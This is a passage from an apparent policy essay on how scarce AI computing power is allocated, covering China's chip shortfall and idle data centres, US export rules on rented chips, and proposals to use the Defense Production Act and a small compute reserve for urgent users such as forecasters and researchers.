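Domestic production is far too small to fill the gap. The Hudson Institute reports that IFP expects Huawei to produce the equivalent of 62,000 to 160,000 of Nvidia's B300 chips in 2026, compared with 6.89 million for American companies. Huawei itself aimed to make about 600,000 of its 910C chips in 2026. Nvidia's leading chips are five to eight times as powerful as Huawei's best, so that target is equivalent to roughly 75,000 to 120,000 B300s, which is within IFP's range.

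SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker, can't buy the most advanced chipmaking machines. Morgan Stanley estimated in 2025 that only about 30 per cent of the chips from SMIC's 7-nanometre process were usable. Chinese chipmakers produced fewer than 20,000 advanced wafers a month in early 2026 and hoped to reach 100,000 within one to two years, according to VnEconomy's *Trung Quốc sẽ tăng gấp 5 lần sản lượng chip tiên tiến*, citing Nikkei Asia. Extra wafers may not be enough, since Epoch AI considers high-bandwidth memory (HBM) the main obstacle to higher output.

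Electricity is a smaller problem in China than in the United States. China generates about twice as much, but Qian points out in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* that power can't replace missing chips and memory. The claim that the compute shortage is a supply problem is therefore easier to test in China than in the United States, where a shortage of powered buildings held back chip use in 2025.

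### The November rule on rented chips

Until November 2026, a Chinese company could legally rent Nvidia chips in Malaysia that it could not import. A Commerce Department rule restricted this from 19 November. Suppliers now need a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre in the world that gives companies with headquarters or a parent in China access to more than 12 million points of processing performance, or about 750 H100s. Officials add up the capacity of linked data centres, so an operator can't avoid the limit by splitting a job between two buildings.

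The rule also covers chips already installed. Operators that were serving Chinese customers above the limit have 90 days to get a licence, and officials will consider applications case by case. In its 1 December guidance, the department gave the deadline as 17 February 2027, according to VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026).

National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) describes two exemptions. One covers chips used only for commercial recommender systems, which choose the products and posts people see, if the necessary paperwork is filed. The other exempts American companies from a separate licence requirement for chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, if the chips go to their own operations there and the companies meet monthly reporting requirements.

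Under the first exemption, a Chinese company could rent thousands of chips abroad to rank videos, but would need a licence to use the same chips to search for new drugs. Officials wrote the rule for security reasons, and a video feed presumably worries them less than a general AI model. But the rule favours one of the least urgent uses of compute. The exemption may not help the biggest Chinese tenants much, because Alibaba and ByteDance develop AI models alongside their commercial services and would have to show that a data centre did only commercial work.

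### What Chinese labs expect to lose

Moonshot, the Beijing company that makes the Kimi models, usually puts out a major release every six months. *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, in The Business Times, cites an unnamed person who said Moonshot expects major releases to be a year or more apart if it loses all its overseas compute. The same person thought the next model, Kimi K4, could slip to about mid-2027, and that capacity available in China could not make up the shortfall. Moonshot is looking for chips to rent in Europe and plans to ask Chinese chipmakers whether it can train on their processors.

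Z.AI, also known as Zhipu, had planned to release its GLM-5.5 model in November. The rule could delay the release until the first quarter of 2027 or later, but the model was already late, partly because American companies had made distillation (training a model on the answers of a more capable one) harder. Some delays that people blame on the rule may therefore have another cause.

The effects will differ between companies. Paul Triolo, a technology policy analyst, told VOA that Moonshot and Alibaba rely more on foreign data centres, while others train on a mix of Nvidia and domestic chips. DeepSeek and Z.AI have been working with Huawei to build systems around its processors.

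In the short term, the rule has left chips without users during a worldwide shortage. Southeast Asia now has spare capacity, according to a Bloomberg report cited in Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat*. Operators there are looking for American customers, and some may have to cut their prices. Aolani, a Singapore cloud company whose main Chinese customer is ByteDance, wants American companies to make up at least 70 per cent of its clients by mid-2027. Chinese companies were renting about a million H100-equivalents abroad. Taking over all of them would give American companies less computing power than the world adds in three weeks. Some operators may find it more profitable to smuggle the chips into China.

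### Empty data centres

In the summer of 2025, China had both a shortage and a glut of compute. Moonshot admitted that its new Kimi K2 model was running very slowly, and DeepSeek reportedly delayed a model to avoid the same problem, according to Mint's *China has top-flight AI models. But it is struggling to run them*. That July, four industry sources told Reuters that China's data centres were using only about 20 to 30 per cent of their capacity, as Malay Mail (2025) reports. Chinese news outlets had already claimed that up to 80 per cent of newly built computing resources were unused, according to AIwire's *China's Race to Build AI Datacenters Has Hit a Wall* (2025).

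Neither figure comes from an audit, and neither covers all of the country's AI chips. A data centre can also count as underused because half its racks are empty, and empty racks hold no chips for anyone else to use. But the government took the problem seriously enough that its planning agency began a national review and aimed to bring at least 60 per cent of the data centres into use by the end of the year, according to Sixth Tone's *Can China’s Unused Data Centers Get a Second Life?*.

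Speculation was one cause. Companies announced more than 500 data-centre projects between late 2023 and early 2024, and state investment in computing centres rose from 2.4 billion yuan in 2023 to 24.7 billion in 2024. A project manager told Reuters that investors and local governments often built without checking demand because they expected the state and state-owned companies to become customers.

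Many of the centres were also poorly located for live services, which need fast responses. A programme called Eastern Data, Western Computing encouraged companies to build in western provinces, where energy is cheap. Remote centres can suit training, but many missed the programme's target of delays of no more than 20 milliseconds by 2025.

Demand for training then fell. In 2024, 144 companies registered to develop large language models, but only about a tenth were still investing in large-scale training after DeepSeek released its cheap and capable models. Most of the others adapted existing models instead. DeepSeek's advance let China do more with each chip, but it also left some training centres without customers, while companies short of compute needed it close to their users.

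Finally, the chips were hard to combine. Some centres had Nvidia chips and others had chips from Huawei or another domestic brand. Each brand has its own software, so an engineer can't run a program written for Nvidia's chips across a mixture without adapting it.

### The national computing network

Beijing's remedy is to connect the centres and sell their capacity through a state-run cloud. In a 2025 presentation, Chen Yili, an engineer at a government think tank, described a system in which customers would say how much computing power they needed and the cloud would find suitable chips. Chen gave 2028 as the target for connecting public computing power nationwide.

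At the end of 2025, the national platform could assign work to about 110,000 petaflops of computing capacity, or 7 per cent of the official total. It monitored 1,129 computing facilities, while the industry ministry had licensed at least 7,000 computing centres. By September 2026 the network's marketplace had more than 10,000 business users and over 200 service providers, according to China Daily's *China bolsters construction of national computing network* (2026). Some locations, such as parts of Inner Mongolia, had also become more useful because they could exchange data with Beijing in five milliseconds or less.

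Officials also tried to stop new centres from standing empty for lack of customers, as earlier ones had. They banned local governments from taking part in small computing projects and planned to require builders to have a purchase agreement and meet a minimum utilization. A larger plan, still at an early stage in June 2026, would spend about 2 trillion yuan ($295 billion) over five years on a unified network. State telecoms companies would run most of it, and at least 80 per cent of the technology would come from domestic suppliers, according to The Insider's *Китай потратит $295 млрд на сеть дата-центров*. If officials enforce the 80 per cent minimum before Chinese factories can supply enough chips, the network's new data centres could stand empty until more chips are available.

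Rental prices suggest that demand for the better chips had recovered well before the network was ready. In early 2026, 聯合新聞網's *量價齊升 陸算力租賃Q1業績狂飆* reported that the price of a one-year H100 contract had risen by nearly 40 per cent in six months. But Chinese compute was still far from a single market that September. Servers with Huawei's 910B chips rented for 12,000 to 19,000 yuan a month and H200 servers for 123,000 to 128,000, according to SMM's *Indices trade flat across the board*. Even for a single version of the 910B, the online price was 42 per cent higher than a telecoms company's.

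The Russian news agency Prime reports that in November 2026 Zheng Zheng, an executive at a Shanghai computing company, still thought the surplus and the shortage existed side by side. Zheng saw the real problem as a mismatch in chip type, timing and location. A Tencent cloud executive added that demand was growing three times as fast as supply, which made the mismatches worse.

Idle compute can take much longer to put to use when many owners hold it in small, incompatible pieces. Even with its powers, the Chinese government expected to need about three years to connect its public computing centres, roughly as long as it takes to build a chip factory. By contrast, Anthropic took over Colossus 1, a large site with one owner, within a month.

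### Which firms the state has favoured

The clearest evidence of state allocation concerns factory capacity. According to the Nikkei report, the government was to coordinate how the growing output of advanced chips was divided, with the largest share going to Huawei, followed by Cambricon, Alibaba's chip company T-Head, Moore Threads and some others. In *China's AI chip race leaves 15 chipmakers chasing SMIC's 7nm capacity*, Liang and Li (2026) consider SMIC's limited capacity a more immediate obstacle to replacing Nvidia than chip design.

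Among the favoured firms, Moore Threads expected its revenue for the first half of 2026 to grow by as much as 149 per cent, and analysts expected a surge at Cambricon, according to The Business Times' *Chinese AI chipmakers poised to gain from Beijing’s tech push*. However, Beijing had also ordered technology companies to find alternatives to Nvidia, so these firms would probably have sold more chips anyway. Iluvatar CoreX, which the Nikkei report does not name among the main recipients, expected its sales to triple.

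Giving Huawei the largest share of wafers makes it easier to pool chips, because chips of one design are easier to pool than chips of 15 designs. But dividing wafers among chip designers doesn't determine which AI users get the finished chips, and there is much less evidence about that. In early 2026 the government authorised DeepSeek to buy H200s, according to Exame's *China amplia produção de chips para IA* (2026). The approval favoured a leading AI lab, but it doesn't show that officials compared DeepSeek's needs with those of a hospital or a university.

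### How far efficiency made up for missing chips

Chinese models have stayed closer to American ones than the difference in compute would suggest. They were about six and a half months behind in late 2026, according to 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips*. IFP calculated that a sixteen-fold advantage in training compute should put the United States about 13 months ahead, and that distillation closed roughly half of that gap (Heffernan, 2026, *United States vs China*).

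If that is right, Chinese labs caught up largely by learning from models that American companies had trained on far more chips. Moonshot denies this and credits the gains in its Kimi K3 model to design changes. Z.AI also points to efficiency, claiming that its GLM-5.4, with 750 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model), matches models three or four times as large. Singh's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips* cites a report by Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher, that DeepSeek, Moonshot and two other companies had developed their latest models on Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which they could not legally import. It is hard to tell from a model's performance whether its developer was unusually efficient or had more chips than outsiders knew about.

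Training efficiency also did less to help labs serve customers. In 2025, Chinese labs had excellent models but too few chips to serve everyone who wanted to use them. Moonshot and DeepSeek let anyone download their models, so companies abroad could run them on their own chips. This helped users and spread the models, but the labs gave up some revenue that might have paid for more compute.

Money is another reason for the gap. Goldman Sachs projected that the big American cloud companies would spend about $764 billion on AI infrastructure and related projects in 2026, compared with $102 billion for China's main technology companies. That ratio, about 7.5 to one, is close to the American lead in total compute supplied since 2022. Chinese companies might have had much less compute than American ones even without export controls. But they may also be spending less because they can't buy the chips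 they want, so the figures don't separate the effect of smaller budgets from the effect of the controls.

### What better allocation could have added

Better allocation of China's idle chips could, in theory, offset much of the loss from the November rule. Suppose a third of the chips in the country work at 25 per cent of capacity and the rest at 60 per cent. If the network raised that third to 60 per cent as well, the country's chips would do 24 per cent more work in total. Replacing all the compute that Chinese companies rent abroad would require about 32 per cent more. In practice, Moonshot needs large groups of closely linked chips, which many of the idle centres can't provide.

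A gain of 24 per cent would reduce a sixteen-fold gap in training compute to about thirteen-fold. Even if every chip in China had been three-quarters idle and Beijing had put them all to full use, the United States would still have had four times as much training compute. A shortage of supply explains most of China's disadvantage, whether the chips are missing because of export controls or because Chinese companies could not afford them.

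China could serve many small urgent projects without any new chips. The 110,000 petaflops that the national platform could assign at the end of 2025 equal between 56,000 and 111,000 H100s, depending on how officials counted. That would cover about a third to two-thirds of the 10,000 university researchers in the earlier example. The platform is supposed to support major scientific research and government services as well as industry. The published figures give the number of connected facilities and registered businesses, but not how much capacity researchers received or how long they waited for it.

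## Rules and reserves that put urgent uses first

Title I of the Defense Production Act, which Congress passed in 1950, lets the US president put some orders ahead of others for national defence. This power can move a customer to the front of a queue for compute. A government can also help urgent users with money, a reserve of borrowed machines, or software that lets one job interrupt another.

### How a rated order works

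Title I orders carry one of two ratings, DO or DX. The Department of Energy's *Priorities and Allocation Program* (2026) reserves DX for programmes of the highest national priority and gives DO to every other approved programme. A supplier must fill DX orders before DO orders, and DO orders before unrated ones.

Having only two grades doesn't prevent the priority inflation of the 1940s, but the rules contain some safeguards. The Pentagon decides which nuclear weapons programmes may use DX, and the agency that runs those programmes must report each year how many orders of each grade it placed and what they cost. Ratings are routine in defence work. According to *A DPA for the 21st Century* (Baker, 2021), a study of how the law applies to AI, the Defense Department alone used Title I more than 300,000 times a year.

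Suppose a hurricane is three days from Florida and federal forecasters need 2,000 more chips. A department such as Homeland Security must first determine that the forecasting programme promotes national defence, which legally includes emergency preparedness. An authorised official then places a rated order with a cloud company. If the company has no free chips, it has to delay or move customers with unrated orders. The forecasters still pay for what they use. If the determination is already on file, this might take hours, but if officials have to start from nothing, the forecasters may not get the chips before the storm arrives.

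Title I also contains a broader power to "allocate materials, services, and facilities", which would allow quotas. Rozenshtein (2026) explains in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can’t Do to Anthropic* that the government used this power in the Korean War to divide aluminium and copper between military and civilian production, but has barely used it since. Energy Department officials must treat any request to use it as "extraordinary" and take it to the department's leaders. Under Commerce Department rules, one kind of allocation order, the set-aside, requires a company to reserve capacity for rated orders that haven't arrived yet.

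Lawyers and analysts describe the conditions for using Title I differently. The Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026) treats two presidential findings as necessary for any use: that a material is scarce and critical to national defence, and that defence needs can't otherwise be met without serious disruption to the civilian market. The statute, as Baker quotes it, requires these findings only for controlling the general distribution of a material to civilians. That reading fits better with the hundreds of thousands of routine orders made each year. If it is right, the forecasters' 2,000 chips need no finding of scarcity. A plan to divide up all American compute probably does, though this is arguable because rented compute is a service and the clause refers to materials.

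### Whether a rating reaches cloud computing

A rated order for rented chips would probably be lawful. The Act covers services as well as goods, and defence officials already use it to buy software and IT services. Baker suggested in 2021 that the government could use the Act to get priority access to cloud computing, either generally or in a crisis.

The usefulness of a rating would depend on the exceptions. Unless the Commerce Department directs otherwise, a company may reject a rated order for a service it doesn't perform. Microsoft rents out chips and would find it hard to refuse on that ground, but Meta could argue that it isn't in the rental business. A company may also turn away a buyer who won't meet its regular terms of sale or payment. Microsoft might insist on its minimum rental of 1,000 Blackwell chips for a year, and a hospital that can't afford the going rent would gain nothing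 from a rating.

Chips that a company uses itself are harder for officials to redirect. A rating puts an order ahead of "any other contract or order", and Google's use of its own chips for search is arguably neither a contract nor an order. Officials might need to use the allocation power instead, but hardly any modern court decisions show how far that power extends.

The purpose also has to count as national defence. The definition is broad enough to cover hurricane forecasting and protecting the electricity grid from hackers, but an ordinary search for a cancer drug doesn't obviously qualify, however urgent it is for patients.

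In February 2026 Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, threatened to use the Act to make Anthropic supply its Claude models without its contractual bans on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. Rozenshtein thought the government's right to buy the ordinary product ahead of other customers was well established, but its power to remove the contract terms was open to argument, and forcing Anthropic to retrain the model would have been even harder to defend. By the end of the week the administration had apparently dropped the threat and moved to label Anthropic a supply chain risk instead, Lawfare reported. Giving the government priority for compute raises fewer of these problems, because a rented H100 is the same product whoever rents it.

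Title VII of the Act could also help, without reallocating any chips. It lets the government survey an industry, with subpoenas if necessary, and President Biden used it in 2023 to make AI developers report on their training runs. Officials could ask cloud companies how many of their chips are idle, how long customers wait and what the largest customers do with the capacity they reserve. Published evidence on all three is poor, and the answers would make it much easier to design a rule about who goes first.

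### What officials did with the Act in 2026

In 2026 the administration used the Act mainly to increase supply. Title III allows loans, subsidies and government purchases for industries that matter to defence, and in April President Trump invoked it for the electricity grid, natural gas, coal and petroleum, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Trump’s DPA Play*. In June he used a provision for voluntary agreements among companies to deal with bottlenecks in munitions production, according to CBS News' *Trump invokes Defense Production Act to boost weapons manufacturing*. The Pentagon asked for about $30 billion for work under the Act in 2027, nearly 100 times what Congress provided for 2026.

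Some of these priority rules could indirectly increase the supply of compute. A March executive order gave the Department of Energy more authority to use Title I for energy contracts, and rated orders could get transformers to a half-finished data centre sooner. But none of these measures give hospitals or universities priority over other buyers of chips.

The Defense Production Act may soon lapse. Congress extended it from January to September 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026). The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Division B—Authorizing Extensions* (2026) then proposed moving the date to 11 December, and the temporary funding law that Trump signed in early September extended the government's defence production powers, according to The Trucker's *Surface transportation among projects funded by new CR signed by Trump*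 (2026). A few provisions are permanent, but not the power to rate orders. Lawmakers were discussing another temporary funding law that would run until February or March, according to Trapnell's *December deadline to avoid US government shutdown looms* (2026), and they could attach a further extension to it. A cloud company would be reluctant to build a system for handling rated orders under a law that Congress renews a few months at a time.

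A House bill would renew the Act until 2031 but let the president use Title I only to deal with a declared national emergency, natural disaster or public health emergency. If it became law, the forecasters in the example would need a declaration before landfall. The university researchers would have no claim unless a president declared their lack of chips an emergency, which is conceivable, since Trump has declared one over energy. The House Financial Services Committee approved the bill by 41 votes to none in April, but by mid-August nobody had introduced a matching bill in the Senate.

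### Priority orders in Europe

The EU Chips Act, in force since September 2023, also allows priority orders, but only in a crisis. The EU's governments must first declare, on a proposal from the European Commission, that a serious chip shortage threatens critical sectors such as health care, energy or transport. The Commission can then order certain chip factories to put products for those sectors first. A factory can ask for an exemption if it can't make the product or the order would be an unreasonable economic burden. A factory that doesn't comply and has no exemption faces a daily penalty of up to 1.5 per cent of its average daily turnover.

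These powers would do little to ease a compute shortage. They apply to factories in Europe, which mostly make chips for cars and industrial machines, and they don't cover cloud services. A European hospital waiting for Nvidia chips could not use them to get ahead of an advertising company.

The EU's method of choosing which factories to cover is more useful. The orders bind only companies that have accepted a special status under the Act or agreed to the obligation in return for public money. A government could make the same bargain with data centre builders, who often want tax breaks, public land or fast grid connections.

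### Buying compute for those who can't pay

A rating helps someone who has money but is stuck in a queue. Many university researchers can't afford the computing they need, and the main American programme to help them is the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR). The National Science Foundation started it as a pilot in January 2024, using time on government supercomputers and donations from companies such as Nvidia and Microsoft. Researchers submit a project, and the programme matches those it accepts with a suitable machine.

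Congress gave it $30 million for 2026, when the five largest cloud companies planned about $690 billion of capital spending. At $4 an hour, the median price of an H200 at the end of 2025, $30 million would rent about 860 chips for a year. Giving 10,000 researchers 16 chips each would take 160,000 chips and cost about $5.6 billion a year. In 2023, a federal task force recommended $2.6 billion over six years. That averages $433 million a year, enough to rent about 12,000 H200s, which is still far short of 160,000.

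Dodge (2024), in *Creating a Public Cloud through the Defense Production Act*, argues that a president could start a public cloud without waiting for new funding from Congress. Title I of the Act would put the government ahead of other buyers of GPUs, and the Act's own fund would pay for them. The fund can carry over up to $750 million from year to year, enough for about 28,000 H200s at the $27,000 that Chinese buyers pay, not counting servers, buildings and electricity. Purchases above $50 million normally need approval from Congress, but presidents often waive that requirement. Dodge admits that the purchase could displace important private uses while chips are scarce.

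The Pentagon's wider request for 2027 included $46 billion for government-owned AI infrastructure, according to MeriTalk's *Senate Panel Seeks to Shift Nearly $69B in Defense Funding*. That is about 1,500 times the NAIRR's budget. House appropriators called the plan for funding it "risky and uncoordinated". Even if Congress paid for it, civilian scientists would have no right to use the machines unless the law gave them one.

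Subsidies are simple and leave existing contracts in place, but they can fail in a shortage. A professor with a grant may still find that a cloud company wants a one-year commitment to 1,000 chips. A public programme can avoid this problem by signing one large contract and dividing the computing time among hundreds of research groups.

### The supercomputers of 2020

The best example of urgent science getting priority is the COVID-19 High Performance Computing Consortium, which the White House, the Department of Energy and IBM set up in March 2020. Governments, universities and companies donated time on their computers. The consortium started with 16 systems with a combined capacity of about 330 petaflops, and grew to 43 members and about 600 petaflops.

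Researchers worldwide could send a short proposal through a single website. A panel of scientists judged its merit and likely benefit, and another group matched it to a suitable machine, often within days. The consortium supported about 100 projects. Some simulated the virus's spike protein, others searched existing drugs for any that might block it, and others modelled how droplets spread through a room. In late 2020 the organisers narrowed their definition of urgency to favour work that might help patients within six months.

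It is hard to name a treatment that reached patients because of the consortium. Drug searches produce long lists of candidates, nearly all of which fail in later tests. We also can't tell from the number of projects how many would have found computing time elsewhere, or how much later they would have finished. The consortium does show that owners can put many different machines behind one application process within weeks, at least when the world agrees on what is urgent and lenders get good publicity.

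The consortium's computing capacity was tiny by today's standards. Its petaflops measured 64-bit arithmetic, which many scientific simulations need. An H100 can do at most about 67 trillion such operations a second, so 600 petaflops is equivalent to about 9,000 H100s. Some new AI chips would be poor substitutes. Nvidia designed the B300 for low-precision AI work, and it is far slower than an H100 at 64-bit arithmetic. If owners filled a reserve with whichever chips they could most easily spare, it might be of little use to a weather forecaster.

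In October 2021 a White House science committee published a blueprint for making the arrangement permanent, called the National Strategic Computing Reserve. A small office would sign agreements with computer owners and experts before an emergency, keep track of what each could offer and rehearse the handover. The Civil Reserve Air Fleet works in a similar way. Airlines promise planes to the military for emergencies, and in return they can compete for its peacetime business. The planes carry ordinary passengers until the government calls for them, so nobody has to pay for a separate, idle fleet.

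A computing reserve could offer cloud companies a similar trade, with government contracts as the reward. Relying on goodwill would be riskier than in 2020, when owners of university and government supercomputers could postpone their own research. A cloud company in 2026 would have to disappoint a paying customer.

### Letting one job interrupt another

An urgent job with priority still has to wait if the machine is full and nobody can stop the jobs already running. Computer scientists at the University of Chicago and Argonne National Laboratory worked on this problem in the mid-2000s with SPRUCE (Special Priority and Urgent Computing Environment). It ran on TeraGrid, a network of supercomputers that American researchers shared.

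SPRUCE separated the decision about who was entitled to priority from the emergency itself:

1. Officials gave trusted users, such as storm forecasters, a "right-of-way token", a code that was valid for a limited amount of urgent computing.
2. The users installed and tested their programs on the machines in advance.
3. When an emergency came, a user activated the token and submitted a job with a level of urgency.
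4. Each computer centre followed its own published policy for that level. It might put the job next in the queue, or stop other jobs at once to make room.

Forecasters used the system in experiments with severe storms. The tokens limited how much urgent time each group could claim. The wartime ratings set no such limit, and today's DO and DX grades don't either. A forecaster who used a token on a routine thunderstorm would have one fewer for a tornado.

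Stopping a job wastes the work done since it last saved its progress. A job that saves once an hour loses half an hour of work on average, so interrupting one that uses 2,000 chips wastes about 1,000 chip-hours, or $4,000 at $4 per chip-hour. If a job of the same size has run for three days without saving, interrupting it wastes 144,000 chip-hours, or $576,000. A well-designed scheduler would therefore stop the first job rather than the second.

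Alibaba's departments already lend each other chips and reclaim them within seconds, so the method works on modern AI chips and at a much larger scale than TeraGrid's. But a live service can't pause until the next day, so most of the interruptible work would be training, research and jobs that process large batches of data overnight.

### One per cent of American compute

These tools can be compared with export controls by asking how many chips each would deliver to urgent users. In spring 2026 about 20 million H100-equivalents were running worldwide, and three-quarters of the world's compute was in the United States, or about 15 million. Reserving 1 per cent would have given urgent users 150,000. Refusing to export a million H200s frees at most 1.7 million for American use, if memory is the limit. Urgent users would gain as much from the refusal only if they received about 9 per cent of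 what it freed:

- share needed = (percentage reserved × American compute) ÷ (H200s refused × 1.7)

American compute has grown since then. Total worldwide sales had reached 31 million by mid-2026. If that total kept growing 2.6-fold a year and chips take three months to install, about 39 million were running by December, roughly 30 million of them in the United States. If installation takes six months, the American figure is about 23 million. The table treats every exported chip as an H200.

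| Case | Reserve gives urgent users | Refusal frees | Share of freed chips they would need |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spring 2026, 1% reserve, one million exports refused | 150,000 | 1.7 million | 9% |
| December 2026, same percentages | 300,000 | 1.7 million | 18% |
| December, six-month installation | 230,000 | 1.7 million | 14% |
| December, the 879,000 approved exports refused | 300,000 | 1.5 million | 20% |
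| December, all 3.4 million requested exports refused | 300,000 | 5.8 million | 5% |
| December, suppliers would have replaced half the memory | 300,000 | 850,000 | 35% |
| December, 89,000 exports refused (about three months of actual sales) | 300,000 | 150,000 | 200%, so impossible |
| December, 0.1% reserve | 30,000 | 1.7 million | 2% |

The share of freed chips that urgent users would receive is unknown, but without a special rule it would probably be very small. If the chips were divided in the ratio of the NAIRR's budget to the cloud companies' capital spending, researchers would get about 74 of the 1.7 million. Even if their true share were 100 times as large, a 0.1 per cent reserve would give them more.

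Refusing an export adds to American compute, and China and perhaps Nvidia lose, while a reserve takes chips from other American users. The loss to those users is modest at present. The world's compute grows by 1 per cent about every four days, so a company that gives up 1 per cent of its chips has roughly as much compute as it would have had the previous week.

A government could also refuse exports and reserve part of the capacity that this frees. The US might not need a new law to put American buyers first, since the Federation of American Scientists notes that Title I of the Defense Production Act lets officials put a domestic defence order ahead of a foreign order. However, an American company's order for computing capacity to rank videos would be unlikely to qualify as a defence order.

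Other customers could use the reserve's chips until an urgent job needs them. Renting 300,000 chips all year at $4 an hour would cost the government about $10.5 billion. If urgent jobs needed the chips 5 per cent of the time, and other customers wanted a 20 per cent discount for accepting interruptions, the government would pay the owners $2.1 billion for the discount and about $400 million for the hours it used. The total of $2.5 billion is about a quarter of the price of renting outright, and large discounts for bulk rentals would reduce both totals. This arrangement suits emergencies better than university research, which needs a steady supply and would use up the 5 per cent in under three weeks.

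### Who decides, and who loses

Any such scheme is weakest at certifying which uses are urgent, since applicants have a reason to exaggerate. SPRUCE and the Covid consortium suggest two partial solutions. Officials can certify types of work in advance, such as storm forecasts or the analysis of a new virus, and let users decide when to claim priority. They can also give each agency a fixed number of urgent hours a year, so that a false alarm uses up hours the agency may need later. Neither method helps with an urgent need that nobody foresaw, so a panel that could meet at short notice would have to control part of the reserve.

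Politics may distort the choice even if the officials are competent. Grabow (2026) argues in *The Defense Production Act*, an essay for the libertarian Cato Institute, that presidents of both parties now use the law to subsidise favoured industries under an ever-wider definition of national defence. Schadlow, who supports the Act, also writes in *Rebooting the Defense Production Act* that officials have used it in hundreds of ways, some less connected to defence than others. In October 2026, Roll Call reported in *Defense Production Act funds steered to GOP-backed energy projects* that money from the Act was going to projects Republicans supported, including a gas pipeline from Pennsylvania to New York.

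The Anthropic dispute also raised the fear that officials would use the power to punish a company. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Threat From Hegseth Faces Democratic Criticism* (2026) reports that Senator Elizabeth Warren said Congress had not passed the Act to let the administration "extort American companies". An official who could take chips from any AI lab at short notice would have strong leverage over all of them, even without using the power.

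These are good reasons to keep the power small and visible. A law could cap the reserve at 1 per cent, take the same percentage from every large owner and require officials to publish each use afterwards. A lobbyist could then win a share of the reserve but could not make a rival give up a larger percentage than other owners. Cloud companies already show favouritism by ranking customers in tiers and refusing competitors. But a customer turned away by Microsoft can try Oracle, and there would be no such alternative for a customer who lost chips to a federal order.

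Broken contracts are the most concrete harm. During the pandemic a rated vaccine order displaced a drug for eye disease, and a semiconductor expert whom Dodge quotes from a 2022 GAO report warned that a defence order for chips might take supply from a maker of lifesaving medical equipment. The Act protects a supplier from damages when a rated order makes it miss another delivery, so the displaced customer bears the loss. A reserve that applied only to new capacity would avoid most of this harm. At the recent rate of growth, about 62 per cent of the chips running a year from now will be new, so reserving 1.6 per cent of the new chips would set aside 1 per cent of all chips within a year without affecting any existing contract.

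Owners may also invest less if they expect the government to take some of their chips. Suppose a data centre takes in $100 million a year and has costs of $90 million. If the government reserved 1 per cent of its capacity without paying, the centre would lose $1 million, a tenth of its profit. If the government paid the normal rent, the owner would lose almost nothing. It would be harder to convince investors that the reserve would stay at 1 per cent. The income tax and many other levies started small and grew, and a later Congress could raise any limit set in law. While chip factories are full, though, slightly weaker investment would hardly reduce the number of chips made.

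### If Taiwan's chips stopped coming

A blockade of Taiwan would leave better allocation as the main option, because factories elsewhere would take years to replace TSMC's. TSMC's Arizona plant could still make some wafers, and officials could put priority ratings on them because the plant is on American soil. But TSMC has relied on Taiwan to package AI chips from Arizona, so some of those wafers might go unpackaged. Amkor packages AI chips outside Taiwan, though on a much smaller scale.

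Chips already in data centres would keep running during a blockade. At the recent rate of growth, designers will have sold about 50 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2026, of which about 10 million will still be waiting for installation. If a blockade began then, the number in operation could keep rising for several months, provided that servers, cooling equipment and other parts kept arriving, before levelling off near 50 million. Without a blockade, cumulative sales would reach about 130 million by the end of 2027.

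Without TSMC's wafers, export controls would lose most of their benefit to American users. Refusing an order for H200s in 2026 frees Korean memory for better chips, but those chips could not be made without the wafers. Only finished chips in warehouses would be worth keeping at home. Owners could still get more out of their chips by writing better software, and Chinese labs have shown how much that can achieve. Otherwise, an urgent user could gain compute only if somebody else gave it up.

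Price would also become a worse guide to need. In Weitzman's comparison of markets with rations, a higher price makes differences in wealth matter more. Chip rents would probably rise steeply in a blockade, because demand for AI has been growing far faster than any owner could improve its software. The richest labs could keep their chips while hospitals, small companies and local governments gave up theirs. The armed forces and the people defending power grids and banks from cyberattacks would also want much more computing power.

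Baker thought the Act's allocation power was suited to emergencies such as a war or a decisive advance in AI by another country, and wanted the government to find the gaps in the law before it needed that power. The gaps that matter for compute are already fairly clear. Officials would need to know who has which chips, whether a rating covers a company's own use of compute, and which programs can safely stop. The Act would also need to still be in force.

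A reserve would hurt other users more in a blockade than it would now. At present, if they lost 1 per cent of their chips, they would recover within four days, but if the total number of chips stopped growing, they would not recover until production resumed. Officials might also want to reserve 10 per cent instead of 1 per cent. In the United States that would be close to four million H100-equivalents, more than twice what OpenAI had at the end of 2025. It would be hard to take that many without interrupting services that millions of people use, some of which may be more urgent than they look.

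Other countries would have claims too. About a quarter of the world's compute is outside the United States, and many foreign companies and governments rent chips inside it. An American rule that put domestic users first would shift the shortage onto foreign users, as the vaccine ratings did, when the United States needed its allies' help with Taiwan. A reserve that admitted certified users from allied countries would leave less for Americans, but the Covid consortium worked that way, and its members had to agree on little more than which proposals should get a few weeks of computing.
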